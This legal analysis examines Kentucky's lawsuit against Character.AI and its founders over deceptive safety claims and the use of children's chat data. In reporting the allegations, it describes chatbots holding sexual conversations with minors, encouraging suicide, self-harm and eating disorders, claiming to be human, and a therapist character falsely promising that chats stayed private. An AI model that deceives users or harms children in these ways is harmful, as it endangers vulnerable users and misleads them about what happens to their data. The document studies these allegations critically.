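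Causation is less of a problem for the sexual conversations. Most people would consider it harmful for an adult product to engage a 13-year-old in sexual role-play, even if the child never became ill. If Coleman can show that the conversation took place and that the user was a child, he has also shown much of the harm.

How much causation Kentucky has to prove depends on which part of the KCPA it uses. A deception claim depends mainly on whether the company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, so Coleman would not need to prove that Character.AI caused either death. Evidence that chatbots sent harmful messages to minors, and that the company knew, could show that its safety promises were misleading even if no child acted on the messages.

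Kentucky's unfairness claim requires more evidence of harm. The complaint alleges that the company's practices caused "substantial injury to Kentucky consumers" that families could not reasonably avoid. Because of that wording, the state will probably need evidence of actual harm in Kentucky, though the harm could be less severe than a death, such as a child's exposure to sexual messages.

The January complaint names no individual Kentucky child, and Horwitz mentioned none in describing the unredacted version. In a statement carried by WKMS (2026), Coleman said that too many children, "including in Kentucky", had fallen prey to the technology. His lawyers argue that some of the company's accounts must belong to Kentuckians because its user records cover the whole country without excluding any state. That is almost certainly true, but it does not show that anyone in Kentucky received one of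 the harmful messages they quote.

The company's data could fill much of this gap. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the records link each chat to the user's profile and to metadata such as an IP address, which often indicates roughly where a person is. With access to these records, Kentucky's lawyers could look for harmful chats from accounts in the state and check each user's declared age. The company also gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Depending on what the scores measured, they might show which users the company thought were in danger and when it first thought so.

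## Why does Kentucky call the company's safety claims deceptive?

In Count I, the Kentucky Attorney General compares what the company told the public about safety with what it allegedly knew. He calls its conduct both deceptive and unfair, two claims with different requirements. Count I also includes two paragraphs about children's data that overlap with Count II.

### What Coleman has to prove

Section 367.170 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Unlawful acts* (2023), outlaws "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce. The section does not define "deceptive", and the Kentucky Supreme Court has told judges to apply the act broadly in favour of consumers.

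Under section 367.190 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (*Injunction*, 2025), Coleman needed only "reason to believe" that the company was breaking this ban and that a suit would be in the public interest to start the case. To win an injunction, he has to prove the practice, but unlike most plaintiffs, he does not have to prove that refusing the injunction would cause irreparable harm or that another legal remedy, such as money, would be inadequate.

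The most useful ruling on the other requirements is *American National University of Kentucky, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2019), which involved a career college with six campuses in Kentucky. From January 2008, the college advertised an "employment rate" on its website. The rate counted graduates in any job, even one unrelated to their studies, so it was usually much higher than the placement rate the college reported to its accreditor. The website did not explain this until February 2011. An earlier attorney general sued under the KCPA and won at trial, and the Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld most of the result.

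The appeal judges held that the state did not have to prove an intent to deceive. They also followed an earlier Kentucky decision that a violation does not require proof that anyone was deceived, so Coleman does not have to show that anyone relied on the company's claims, such as a parent who let a child sign up because of its safety page. The judges rejected the college's request for "clear and convincing" proof, the heavier standard used for fraud, so the ordinary civil standard applies to Coleman's claim.

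Coleman also does not have to prove an injury to win civil penalties for deception. The penalty section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Penalties*, has stated this expressly since 27 April 2026. When Coleman sued, the section required a wilful violation and did not mention injury. That earlier wording appears, struck out, in a committee draft of the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to operations in the Office of the Attorney General* (2026). The two sides may argue about whether the new text covers statements made before April 2026, but Coleman has a good argument under either version.

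It is harder for a private customer to sue. Ezel's *Consumer Protection UDAP Demand Letter* quotes KRS 367.220, which allows a customer to sue only after buying or leasing something for personal, family or household use and losing money or property as a result. A parent whose child used the free app might have no such loss.

Coleman still alleges more than the minimum. He writes that the company's statements and omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers and were "material", meaning they would matter to a consumer's decision. He also alleges substantial harm to minors and families in Kentucky, which matters more to his unfairness claim than to his deception claim.

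### Unfair means unconscionable

A company can be unfair without saying anything false, for example by accurately describing an outrageous deal. KRS 367.170 sets a high bar for unfairness claims by stating that "unfair shall be construed to mean unconscionable". The term is most familiar from contract law, where it describes a deal so oppressive or one-sided that a court will not enforce it. The section does not explain how to apply that idea to a free chatbot app.

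Coleman calls the company's practices unconscionable. He also says they "offend public policy", are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and caused harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Those additional phrases resemble the broader tests for unfairness in federal law and in other states. The company could object that Kentucky's legislature chose the narrower word "unconscionable". However, the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let Coleman's unfairness claim against TikTok proceed on similar allegations.

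Coleman argues that nobody should offer children a chatbot that acts like a devoted friend and lacks working safeguards, however honestly the company describes it. The company could reply that many users enjoy the product and that some benefit from it. Coleman alleges in Count II, but not in Count I, that the harm outweighs any benefits.

### The safety statements

Coleman alleges that the company "consistently and continuously" told the public that Character.AI was safe for all users, including minors, and then lists statements from January 2023 to October 2025. The company doesn't say this outright in any of the statements he quotes, so he has to argue that they gave that impression.

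Whether a safety claim is deceptive depends largely on whether it is a statement of fact, sales talk, or a promise. A statement of fact can be checked and found false. Sales talk, which lawyers call puffery, is too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to take literally. Promises are harder to classify because breaking a promise does not make it false when it was made. But a promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or repeated it after learning that the promise was not being kept.

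The earliest statement is from a podcast on 21 January 2023, where Shazeer said the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". This is a prediction with some sales talk in it, and it mentions neither children nor safety. But researchers can measure whether a product helps depressed people, and a prediction can mislead if the speaker has no basis for it. In the same interview, Shazeer compared the work to chemistry in the days of alchemy, when people tried things to see what happened. That suggests he had little evidence for his prediction. The comparison also helps the company, because anyone who heard the whole interview would have known that the product was an experiment.

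A worried parent might be more likely to read the company's Safety Center, a page on its support website. Coleman dates the text to "as early as January 2024", though the archived copy his lawyers cite is from 24 February. The company said there that it took safety "seriously", which is too vague to test. It also promised to design its policies to avoid harm and to use them as "a north star" as its products developed. Coleman could test that promise against internal records of what the company did when safety conflicted with growth.

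The statement on that page most useful to Coleman is that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". If "should never" means that the product is built not to produce such responses, the chats he quotes are evidence that the claim was false. But the phrase could also describe a standard the company was aiming for, which it could miss without making the statement false. Both readings are natural, but a parent looking for reassurance could easily take it the first way.

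According to Coleman, the company also promised on that page not to allow 12 kinds of content, including pornography, sexual exploitation of minors, material that glorifies self-harm, and impersonation "of any kind". The company did have these rules, but publishing a rule also implies some effort to enforce it, and moderation records could show how much effort the company made. The ban on impersonation is the easiest to test because celebrity imitations were an ordinary, visible part of the product. The company could answer that an obvious imitation is not an impersonation. Even if Coleman won that argument, an unenforced rule about celebrities would be weak evidence of danger to children.

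Coleman attributes the other three statements to Karandeep Anand, the chief executive in 2025. In July, Anand reportedly said that work to keep the platform safe, especially for young users, was continuing. The complaint cites a CNN article for this statement and doesn't put it in quotation marks, so it may be the reporter's paraphrase. The statement is a weak example of deception, because the company was adding safeguards and "continuing" implies that the work was unfinished.

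In August, Anand told *Fast Company* that the company's "goal" was an engaging space that was also safe for everyone. He said automated classifiers, the trust and safety team and users themselves would moderate the new community feed. Those details are checkable and were probably accurate, since the company told Australia's regulator that it used classifiers and employed moderators at about that time. But Anand was describing a public feed, and most of Coleman's evidence concerns private chats. To use this statement, Coleman has to argue that parents would have thought it described the whole platform.

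In October, Anand said the company needed to "keep building the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes". The complaint gives no source for the quotation. "Safest on the planet" sounds like sales talk, although "keep building" could imply the platform was already the safest. Coleman could try to disprove that by comparing the platform with its rivals, but the complaint contains no such comparison.

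A better example is the company's reported statement to *60 Minutes* in December 2025 that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". Coleman calls this deceptive in passing in a different part of the complaint but leaves it off his main list. It is a claim about the past, and "always" includes the launch in 2022. Coleman can compare it with an April 2023 interview in which Shazeer said the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". The company could say that it worked quickly and still put safety first, but its internal records should help show whether that is true.

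### What the company left out

Coleman also lists eight things that the company allegedly never told Kentucky consumers after the 2022 launch. Six concern the chats. He says the company should have disclosed that chatbots would:

- claim to be real
- manipulate users psychologically and encourage isolation
- hold sexually explicit or abusive conversations
- encourage suicide and self-harm
- encourage eating disorders
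- encourage drug and alcohol use.

The other two are that the company had no effective way to check ages and that its parental controls were largely ineffective.

A seller does not have to disclose every drawback, but an omission is most clearly deceptive when it makes a statement misleading. American National's graduates did have jobs, but prospective students could not tell that the rate included jobs outside the graduates' field. Coleman can similarly argue that Character.AI misled parents by writing about its commitment to safety without telling them about reports of sexual chats with minors.

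He also alleges that the company had information about the risks that neither the public nor the government could get. This supports his case because parents could not easily have discovered the problem themselves. A parent who tried a character for ten minutes might see nothing wrong, even if the same character would turn sexual after weeks of conversation.

Coleman has a weaker argument if the company said nothing. KRS 367.170 does not list required warnings, and Coleman cites no specific rule requiring them for chatbots. He refers instead to "established principles of product design and consumer disclosure". If the judge dismisses the safety statements as sales talk, Coleman will have fewer company statements that warnings could have corrected. He could still argue that offering characters from children's programmes implied that the app was suitable for children.

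His allegation that the company disclosed these things "at no time" is also too broad. The help page about characters "pretending to be real" gave users some warning that a character might claim to be human. In October 2024 the company announced changes to make minors less likely to encounter sensitive or suggestive content, which implied that they could encounter it. Two months later, a spokesperson told CBS News that users reported their own ages. The company did not release its parental tool until March 2025, so it could not have hidden the tool's weaknesses before then.

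Coleman also alleges that the company gave no "clear, conspicuous, or effective warning" of sexual, violent or psychologically harmful material. This allegation is narrower and easier to defend. Disclosures on a help page and a company blog do not refute it, because many parents would never have seen them.

### What makes a violation wilful

Coleman can get an injunction without proving anyone's state of mind. For civil penalties, he must show that the violation was "willful". The act does not define the word, so the Kentucky Court of Appeals approved a dictionary definition that covers a conscious wrong or evil purpose, "or at least inexcusable carelessness". Ignoring clear warnings could therefore qualify, but an ordinary mistake does not.

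In February 2011 the college, American National, added an explanation of how it calculated its employment rate. The trial judge found that the revised page still broke the law but that the violation was no longer wilful, and he imposed no penalty for that period. Character Technologies could argue that its own notices and safeguards show similar good faith. Under the 2026 penalty section, good or bad faith can also affect the size of a penalty.

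To show what the founders knew, Coleman first points to their work at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. He says Google declined to release LaMDA and De Freitas's earlier model, Meena, because of safety concerns. He also cites a February 2022 paper on LaMDA and alleges that the founders launched Character.AI seven months later without finishing the safety work the paper called for.

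Coleman's timeline is inconsistent. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA seemed sentient, or able to feel. Coleman writes that Google then decided not to release it, and that the founders left and "immediately founded" their company. But he also dates the company's founding to 2021, so they cannot have left because of that episode. They could still have learned from it before the September launch, but knowing that users might think a chatbot was conscious is different from knowing that it would encourage a child to self-harm.

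Coleman also claims Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release", but he gives no source for those words. In the April 2023 interview that Coleman does cite, Shazeer said large companies "have concerns around launching products that can say anything". This shows Shazeer knew the product was unpredictable, but it is a milder admission than the one Coleman attributes to him.

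The evidence from after the launch is more specific. It includes Garcia's lawsuit, the hundreds of user reports about self-harm in mid-2025, and the March 2025 email to the help centre. In that email, according to messages Horwitz quoted from the unredacted complaint, a user said a chatbot had urged suicide. Count I also cites news coverage of lawsuits, a Texas investigation and demands from US senators. Coleman would have to prove the accusations in that coverage, but the coverage could help show that the company had been warned.

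The Safety Center text is Coleman's most specific evidence of a safety claim, but the archived copy predates Garcia's lawsuit. The company knew much more by the time Anand spoke in 2025, but his statements were vaguer or concerned the community feed. Coleman therefore needs internal records showing what the company knew by early 2024, or proof that it kept the Safety Center text online after it learned of the failures.

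### An example: the rule on self-harm

Coleman could, for example, base a claim of a violation on the company's rule against content that glorifies self-harm. He would first prove that the rule was on the company's website, using the archived copy from February 2024. He would then argue that a reasonable parent would take the rule to mean that the company kept such content off the platform, or at least removed it when it became popular.

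To show that this was misleading, Coleman could use *Futurism*'s November 2024 investigation of popular pro-anorexia characters. The company could object that the rule mentioned self-harm, not eating disorders. Coleman would answer that parents would not draw that distinction. Because the investigation came nine months after the archived page, he would also have to show either that the rule was still online in November or that such characters already existed in February.

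If he succeeded, he would have shown a deceptive practice and have grounds for an injunction, without having to find a parent who had read the rule or a child who had become ill. For a penalty, he would also need evidence of wilfulness, such as user reports that staff ignored or a decision to leave the characters up. Missing one character might be an ordinary mistake, but missing many popular ones that staff could have found by searching their own site would look more like inexcusable carelessness.

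### How the company could answer

The company can point first to the notice in every chat that the character is not a real person. This is a good response to the claim that it hid that users were talking to software, though Coleman replies that characters sometimes contradicted the notice. His other allegations are harder to answer this way, because a child can know that a character is artificial and still be harmed by what it writes, and the notice gave parents no information about sexual messages or encouragement to self-harm.

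The company can also argue that its published rules were instructions to users, not a guarantee that everyone would follow them, just as a shop that bans shoplifting isn't claiming that nobody steals from it. This argument works fairly well for characters that users created, but less well for the replies, which the company's own model generated. The Safety Center sentence about harmful responses was also about "our product", not about how users should behave.

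The safeguards that the company added from October 2024 are probably its best evidence against wilfulness, because reviewing characters, building a separate model for teenagers and then ending their open-ended chats suggests some concern for their safety. Coleman calls these measures insufficient and describes the later ones as "late, vague, and voluntary". He could also use them as evidence about the earlier product, by asking why the company had written so confidently about safety in February if it needed a separate model to protect teenagers in December 2024. But improving a product does not prove that earlier statements about it were dishonest, so he would still need evidence of what the company knew at the time.

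Finally, the company can say that most of its statements were goals it sincerely tried to meet. It might cite *Keaton*, a 2013 Kentucky case about a funeral home that buried a woman in the wrong plot. The court held that the KCPA does not cover simple incompetence in carrying out a contract unless the business acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The company could argue that its filters similarly failed to deliver what it had promised. American National relied on *Keaton* in 2019, but the Kentucky Court of Appeals rejected its argument because *Keaton* concerned poor performance of a contract, while the college's case concerned misleading advertising. Character Technologies would therefore have to persuade Judge Shepherd that its public statements about safety were more like promises in a contract than advertisements.

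## Did the company misuse children's data under Kentucky law?

Counts II, III and IV of Kentucky's complaint all allege that the company collected what minors told its chatbots and used it for business without their parents' consent. Count II, under the KCPA, is the strongest of the three. Count III relies on the state's new privacy law, the KCDPA, and has several procedural problems. Count IV cites laws that mostly deal with other situations.

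### What the company allegedly collected

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company collected the content of chats, users' declared ages and "session metrics", or records of how people use the app. In Count II he adds names, preferences and emotional or health-related disclosures. He says children volunteered these because the company designed its characters to simulate friendship, empathy and trust. Over several months, a child who thinks of a character as a friend may tell it about her family, her body and her fears, which is much more than the birth date she enters at sign-up.

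The company stores every chat on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In their October notice to the bankruptcy court, which Bot Mutiny summarised, Kentucky and other states listed audio calls, device identifiers and subscribers' payment details among the company's data. They argued that some chats reveal so much about a person's job, home and location that removing the name would not make them anonymous. Their argument matters because the KCDPA does not protect data that nobody can reasonably link to a person.

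Coleman says the company used the data to train its language model and to earn subscription revenue. Some minors paid the company directly, including Sewell Setzer, who had a monthly subscription. Subscribers' characters have better memory, so a child's earlier disclosures could become part of what the child was paying for. Otherwise the link to revenue is indirect, because chats improve the model and a better model attracts subscribers. Coleman does not estimate how much money the company made this way.

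The lack of parental consent should be easier to prove. Users could type in a birth date without involving a parent, and Coleman alleges that the company had no effective way to ask a parent's permission. The Parental Insights emails did not ask parents to approve data collection either.

### How chats become training data

Character.AI has to process a user's message to answer it, but this does not change the model. Training on the chat is a separate use, and the company could have provided the service without it.

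Developers can fine-tune a language model that has already learned from general text by training it further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular task. To fine-tune a model on chats, a developer can take a stored conversation and cut it off just before one of the character's replies. The model assigns a probability to each word of the reply that followed. The training program turns each probability into an error score, usually the negative of its natural logarithm. A word given a 10% chance scores about 2.3, and one given a 50% chance scores about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the score. After many repetitions, the model tends to write replies like those in the examples.

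The developer also needs to know which replies are worth imitating. Users can show this by rating a reply, asking for a different one or continuing to chat. Coleman calls the company's practice "participatory finetuning", presumably because people help to train the model by using it, and says users did not consent.

Usage records could make this more troubling because they show which replies keep people talking. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein said on *60 Minutes* that AI products use children's data to keep children engaged for as long as possible. If the company trained its model to lengthen conversations, it would have treated a lonely child who chatted all night as a success. But Coleman does not say which signals the company used, or how much of its training data came from minors.

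Training also makes data harder to withdraw, because deleting a chat from a server does not reverse the changes it made to the model's weights. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that a model may retain personal information from its training data and that people can sometimes recover it. Any one child's chats probably had a tiny effect on the model, as the company could argue, but that does not answer the objection that the company needed permission to use them.

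### What the company told users about their data

In Count I, Coleman alleges that the company concealed its use of children's data for training and revenue. The company has a public page about its training data which, according to Jones, discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. Jones does not say when the page was published. If it has been online since 2022, it would be difficult to call the practice concealed, but a page published in 2026 would not have informed anyone who signed up in 2023.

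Coleman also alleges that the company repurposed user data "retroactively", meaning that it collected chats for one purpose and later used them for another. To test this, a court would compare the privacy policy in force when a child wrote a message with what the company later did with it. The public version of the January complaint does not quote the privacy policy, which is a surprising gap in a claim about concealment. The company may have kept the evidence a court would need. Jones reported that the company told a proposed buyer it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied.

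Bot Mutiny reported that the policy did not promise that the company would never transfer users' data. This matters mostly for the bankruptcy sale, but the company could also argue that anyone who read the policy knew that others might one day hold their chats.

Many of the policy's readers were children, who are unlikely to understand what it means to train a model on their messages, even if the policy explains it clearly. Some characters also falsely assured users that their chats were private. The states' notice describes a test by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, in which a character posing as a therapist wrote, according to Jones, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

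If the company stored and trained on chats like that one, the promise was false, and it would have mattered to a child deciding whether to confide in the character. The notice that characters are not real people would not correct the false promise, because a user can know that a therapist is fictional and still believe that the conversation is private. The test would help Coleman more if it showed that characters made such promises often, or to accounts registered to minors.

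### Count II: why Kentucky uses an older law

Kentucky's general privacy law took effect on 1 January 2026, but most of the alleged conduct took place between September 2022 and November 2025. Kentucky courts do not apply a new statute to earlier conduct unless the legislature has expressly told them to. Coleman therefore relies on the KCPA, which was in force throughout that period.

The KCPA has other advantages for him. It protects teenagers as well as younger children, and he can seek penalties for past wilful violations without first giving the company time to fix them. But under it he has to show that the practice was unconscionable.

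He argues that the company took advantage of children who could not protect themselves. It gave them a simulated friend whose manner encouraged them to confide, he says, then used what they told it for profit. He says the children did not understand this exchange and their parents did not know about it.

The company could answer that many free services collect user data and that AI companies commonly train on chats. It could add that children got a more enjoyable app in return, because training improved the model. A judge might accept this as an ordinary bargain for adults, but it is harder to defend when a 12-year-old is describing her mental health to a character that behaves like a boyfriend or a therapist.

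A more serious weakness is that Coleman does not explain how the use of data injured anyone. He alleges "substantial injury to Kentucky consumers" but does not describe a leak, a theft or a stranger reading a child's chats. He could argue that the loss of privacy is itself an injury, or that training made the characters more habit-forming. The second argument would connect Count II to his evidence about self-harm and sexual conversations, but he would need internal records showing what the company trained its model to do.

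Coleman also says the practice offends public policy, and he cites state and federal privacy laws as evidence of that policy. The KCDPA is awkward evidence because the legislature passed it in 2024 but delayed it until 2026, so the company can argue that lawmakers chose to give businesses time before the new duties began.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is more useful because it covered the whole period. It requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, had also shown that the consequences could extend to AI models. In 2022, the year Character.AI launched, an order required WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy any models built with data from children under 13, as Jones noted. A company that planned to train on users' chats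 therefore had some warning that children's data needed special care.

For conduct since January 2026, the company can also argue that the legislature has written a specific privacy law that gives businesses a chance to correct violations, and that Coleman should not be able to skip that step by calling the same conduct unfair under the KCPA. Coleman has a reasonable answer, because the new law's enforcement section does not expressly replace the KCPA. The dispute would affect only a small part of Count II, because most of the conduct happened before 2026.

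### What the KCDPA protects

The Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 367.3611 to 367.3629* set out what the KCDPA means by personal data, which is information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with that information, including collecting, using, storing and analysing it. The act gives extra protection to "sensitive data", which includes:

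- personal data indicating racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, a mental or physical health diagnosis, sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status
- genetic or biometric data that a company processes to identify a specific person
- personal data collected from a known child
- a person's precise location, to within 1,750 feet.

The KCDPA normally requires a business to get a consumer's consent before processing sensitive data. If the consumer is a known child, section 367.3617 instead requires the business to process the data "in accordance with" COPPA. The KCDPA also uses COPPA's definition of a child as anyone younger than 13. In practice, the business usually needs verifiable parental consent, which means using a method that gives reasonable assurance that the person agreeing is the child's parent.

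Coleman claims in Count III that the company needed parental consent to process "minors'" data. That is too broad, because a 15-year-old is a minor but not a child under the KCDPA, which does not require parental consent for her.

Her chats could still be sensitive for another reason, such as revealing her sexual orientation or a diagnosis of depression. The company would then need her own consent, which the act defines as a clear affirmative act showing specific and informed agreement. Coleman does not make this argument in Count III, although it might suit him better because it would cover teenagers and adults, and he would not have to prove that the company knew anyone's age. But it would not cover every emotional disclosure, since a teenager who writes that she feels hopeless has not necessarily revealed a diagnosis.

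The act also lets Kentuckians find out whether a business holds their data, access it, correct it and have it deleted, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Rights of Kentuckians under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act*. But a parent cannot sue over a violation, because only the attorney general can enforce the act.

### Is the company large enough for the act to apply?

The KCDPA, which the Kentucky General Assembly passed as *An Act relating to consumer data privacy*, applies only to businesses that control or process the personal data of at least 100,000 Kentucky residents in a calendar year, or at least 25,000 if the business gets more than half of its gross revenue from selling personal data. Coleman alleges that the company earned its money from subscriptions. The act does not count a transfer of data in a bankruptcy as a sale, so the auction would not help the company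 meet the revenue test.

Count III does not mention the 100,000 threshold. WKMS reported that Coleman claimed "tens of thousands" of active Kentucky users, which seems to fall short of it. But the act counts everyone whose data the company processes, including by storing it, so someone who tried the app in 2023 and never returned would still count if the company kept her account.

At the national sign-up rate, Kentuckians would have opened roughly 290,000 accounts. That would put the company over the threshold unless users averaged nearly three accounts each. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that Coleman could meet the requirement with the company's own records.

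### A law that was one week old

The KCDPA was already in force when Coleman sued, but his lawyers write that the company's conduct "will violate" the act "upon its effective date". They may have written this part in 2025 and not updated it, since their footnotes show that they last checked most of their online sources in November of that year.

The wording may also be deliberate, since Count III's heading limits the claim to "Declaratory and Prospective Relief". Coleman asks for a declaration (a formal ruling on the parties' legal rights) that the conduct will violate the act if it continues, and for an injunction against future violations. He does not ask for money under the KCDPA, and the list of requests at the end of the complaint does not mention the act.

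The company could object that this claim is hypothetical. Coleman does not describe any child whose data the company collected after 1 January, and the company said it had closed open-ended chat to under-18s by then. Judges are generally reluctant to rule on violations that may never happen.

Coleman's best reply is that the company could fall under the act without collecting anything new. He calls the company's collection and processing "ongoing". If it still stored chats from known children on 1 January, it was processing sensitive data from that day. The act's definition of sensitive data does not exclude information that a business collected before 2026. Coleman also alleges that children were still using false birth dates to get into open-ended chats, though the company may not have known those users were children.

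### The missing cure notice

The KCDPA gives a business a chance to "cure", or correct, a violation before the state seeks money for it. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Enforcement authority of Attorney General* (2024) requires the attorney general to give the business 30 days' written notice before starting "any action for violation" of the act. The notice must identify the specific provisions that he says the business has violated or is violating. Coleman's complaint does not mention such a notice.

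No business could have violated the act before 1 January 2026. Even if Coleman had sent a notice that same day, the 30 days would have ended on 31 January, more than three weeks after he sued. The company therefore has a strong argument that Count III was premature.

Coleman could reply that Count III asks for a ruling about future conduct, so it is not an action "for violation". This fits his lawyers' use of "will violate". But that reply would weaken his argument that the company was already breaking the law by storing old chats. A judge may also think that a request for an injunction under the act is the kind of action the legislature had in mind.

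The attorney general could also argue that the company already knew his concerns, since it had been in contact with his office for months before the suit. That is unlikely to be enough, because the act requires written notice identifying specific provisions. It would be more practical to send a proper notice and then ask to amend or refile the claim. A dismissal for lack of notice would not decide whether the company had handled children's data lawfully.

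A cure would also have limited effect. If a business corrects the violation within 30 days and promises in writing not to violate the act again, the attorney general cannot sue it for damages. The act does not say that a cure prevents him from seeking an injunction. If the business continues to violate the act after 30 days, or breaks its written promise, he can seek up to $7,500 for each continued violation, plus the reasonable costs of the investigation and the case.

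The act calls this money "damages," although the attorney general does not have to prove a loss of that amount. Coleman can seek it only for violations that continue after the cure period or break the written promise, so he cannot use it to punish the company for what it did from 2022 to 2025.

The enforcement section has no rule for counting violations. If each child counted as one violation, 1,000 Kentucky children under 13 could cost the company up to $7.5 million. The total could be far higher if each stored chat counted as one.

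The section also does not explain what counts as a cure. The company could delete the chats of children it had identified and start asking parents for consent. Coleman might say this was not enough if the company kept using a model trained on those chats. The company could reply that the act protects personal data, and that a model's weights are not personal data unless someone can extract information about an identifiable child from them.

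### Which children did the company know about?

The KCDPA's special rule for children covers only a "known child", a limit The Record left out when it described the act as requiring parental consent to collect data from children under 13. The act does not define "known". The word most naturally means that the company knew a particular user was under 13, though a court might decide that a company also "knows" what it has deliberately avoided finding out.

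If a 12-year-old signed up with a false birth date, the company can say it had no reason to know the child's real age. On this reading, a weak age check helps the company under the KCDPA, because the company then knows of fewer users who are children.

Coleman's most important reply is his allegation that the company tracked its US users by age group, "including declared minors and children under 13". If its records listed users under 13, the company could hardly say that it knew of none. The records might include early users who gave their real ages, or the company might have estimated some ages from behaviour. A declared age would be much better proof than an estimate that the company knew a user was under 13.

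The account figures that the states published in October do not settle this, because they include no separate number for under-13s. The states' point that the company probably classed many minors as adults does not help Coleman here, because the company can most easily deny knowing about the children it had recorded as adults.

Coleman could look for further proof in the chats, where children sometimes mention their age or school year. The company stored those messages and ran software on them. It could answer that scanning messages for sexual content does not reveal a user's age. This answer became weaker in late 2025, when the company began using software to estimate users' ages. If that software marks a user as probably under 13, the company will struggle to claim that it did not know. Better age checks could therefore protect more children but also make the company responsible for more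 of them under the act.

COPPA itself covers services directed to children even if the operator does not know a particular user's age. Coleman could argue that characters from *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey* made at least part of Character.AI such a service. But the KCDPA applies COPPA's rules only to the data of a known child, so this argument helps him more on public policy in Count II than on Count III.

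In its defence, the company can also quote Coleman's lawyers, who write that its October 2025 plan to start identifying minors suggests "they do not know which of its users are minors". Coleman can argue in the alternative that the company either knew or chose not to find out. Choosing not to find out might count as wilful under the KCPA, but it may not make a child "known" under the KCDPA.

### Count IV: laws written for other situations

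Coleman bases Count IV on two Kentucky statutes and two sections of the state constitution.

KRS 365.732 is Kentucky's data breach law (Ezel, *State Data Breach Notification Letter*, 2026). It requires businesses to notify Kentucky residents when an unauthorised person obtains certain kinds of personal data. Coleman says the company's security was inadequate, but he does not allege a breach or a failure to report one. Without a breach, the company had no duty under this law to notify anyone.

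KRS 365.734 restricts what cloud computing companies can do with school students' data. It is closer to Coleman's concern because it deals with businesses that use young people's information for their own purposes. But the law is about services provided to schools, and Character.AI is an entertainment app that children sign up for themselves. Coleman does not allege that any Kentucky school gave its students accounts. He would have to persuade the judge that the law protects a child as a "student" even when she is using an app unconnected to her school.

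Section 1 of the Kentucky Constitution lists basic rights, including liberty and the pursuit of safety and happiness. Kentucky courts have also found a right to privacy in the constitution. Section 10 protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. Both sections mainly limit the government, but Character Technologies is a private company.

Coleman also cites *Kentucky New Era v. City of Hopkinsville*, a 2013 Kentucky Supreme Court decision. A newspaper had asked the city for police records, and the court let the city black out details such as home addresses and telephone numbers. The decision supports the general idea that people have a privacy interest in their personal details, but it does not establish that a private company needs a parent's permission to store a child's chats.

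These laws may help Coleman more as support for Count II, where he cites them as evidence that Kentucky's public policy favours privacy. As a separate claim, Count IV also lacks a clear penalty, since his lawyers ask for civil penalties but do not identify a provision that would set the amount.

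## Why are the two founders sued, and can a Kentucky court judge them?

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas ran Character Technologies until they returned to Google in August 2024. Attorney General Coleman is suing them personally as well as the company, which puts their own money at risk, and that matters more now that the company is bankrupt.

Coleman has to show that each founder is personally liable for practices carried out in the company's name. He also has to show that the court has personal jurisdiction, or power over a particular defendant, which depends on that defendant's ties to the state. Both founders live in California, so a Kentucky judge might have no power to rule against Shazeer even if he did everything Coleman alleges.

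### What Coleman says each man did

The Kentucky Attorney General describes Shazeer, the former chief executive, as the "central technical architect" of Character.AI. He alleges that Shazeer personally coded and designed a substantial part of the language model, approved its release, and controlled product safety, the user interface and data collection. He also says Shazeer owned most of the company's shares and raised its venture capital, helped by the reputation Shazeer had built over 20 years at Google.

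The allegations against De Freitas, the former president, are similar but less specific. Coleman says De Freitas also wrote much of the model, supervised its deployment, directed employees and helped incorporate and fund the company. But the passage on De Freitas ends by blaming the injuries on "Shazeer's personal decisions", apparently because the lawyers copied the sentence from the passage on Shazeer. They can easily correct that, but none of the safety statements Coleman lists came from De Freitas, which is a bigger problem.

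The date the founders left also limits what Coleman can blame on them. They were in charge when Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta died and when the company published its Safety Center text, but had left before Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. The 2025 chats and Karandeep Anand's safety statements came after that lawsuit, and the KCDPA took effect more than a year after the founders left. Coleman therefore relies heavily on their earlier work at Google to show what they knew.

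### What happened at Google

De Freitas started building a chatbot at Google around 2018 as a side project, and Shazeer joined later, according to Business Insider's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. They called it Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which De Freitas published under the surname Adiwardana, describes a version trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. On a measure of whether replies made sense and fitted the conversation, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. A separate program filtered out potentially sensitive or toxic replies.

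The two men wanted the public to use their chatbot. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Fox Business, said they asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for AI safety and fairness. The pair quit in 2021.

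This supports Coleman's main point, that the founders knew of safety objections before they launched Character.AI. His timeline has them leaving Google after the June 2022 dispute over whether LaMDA was sentient, but the LaMDA paper, first posted in January 2022, already marks both men's contributions as "Work done while at Google", which implies that they had left by then.

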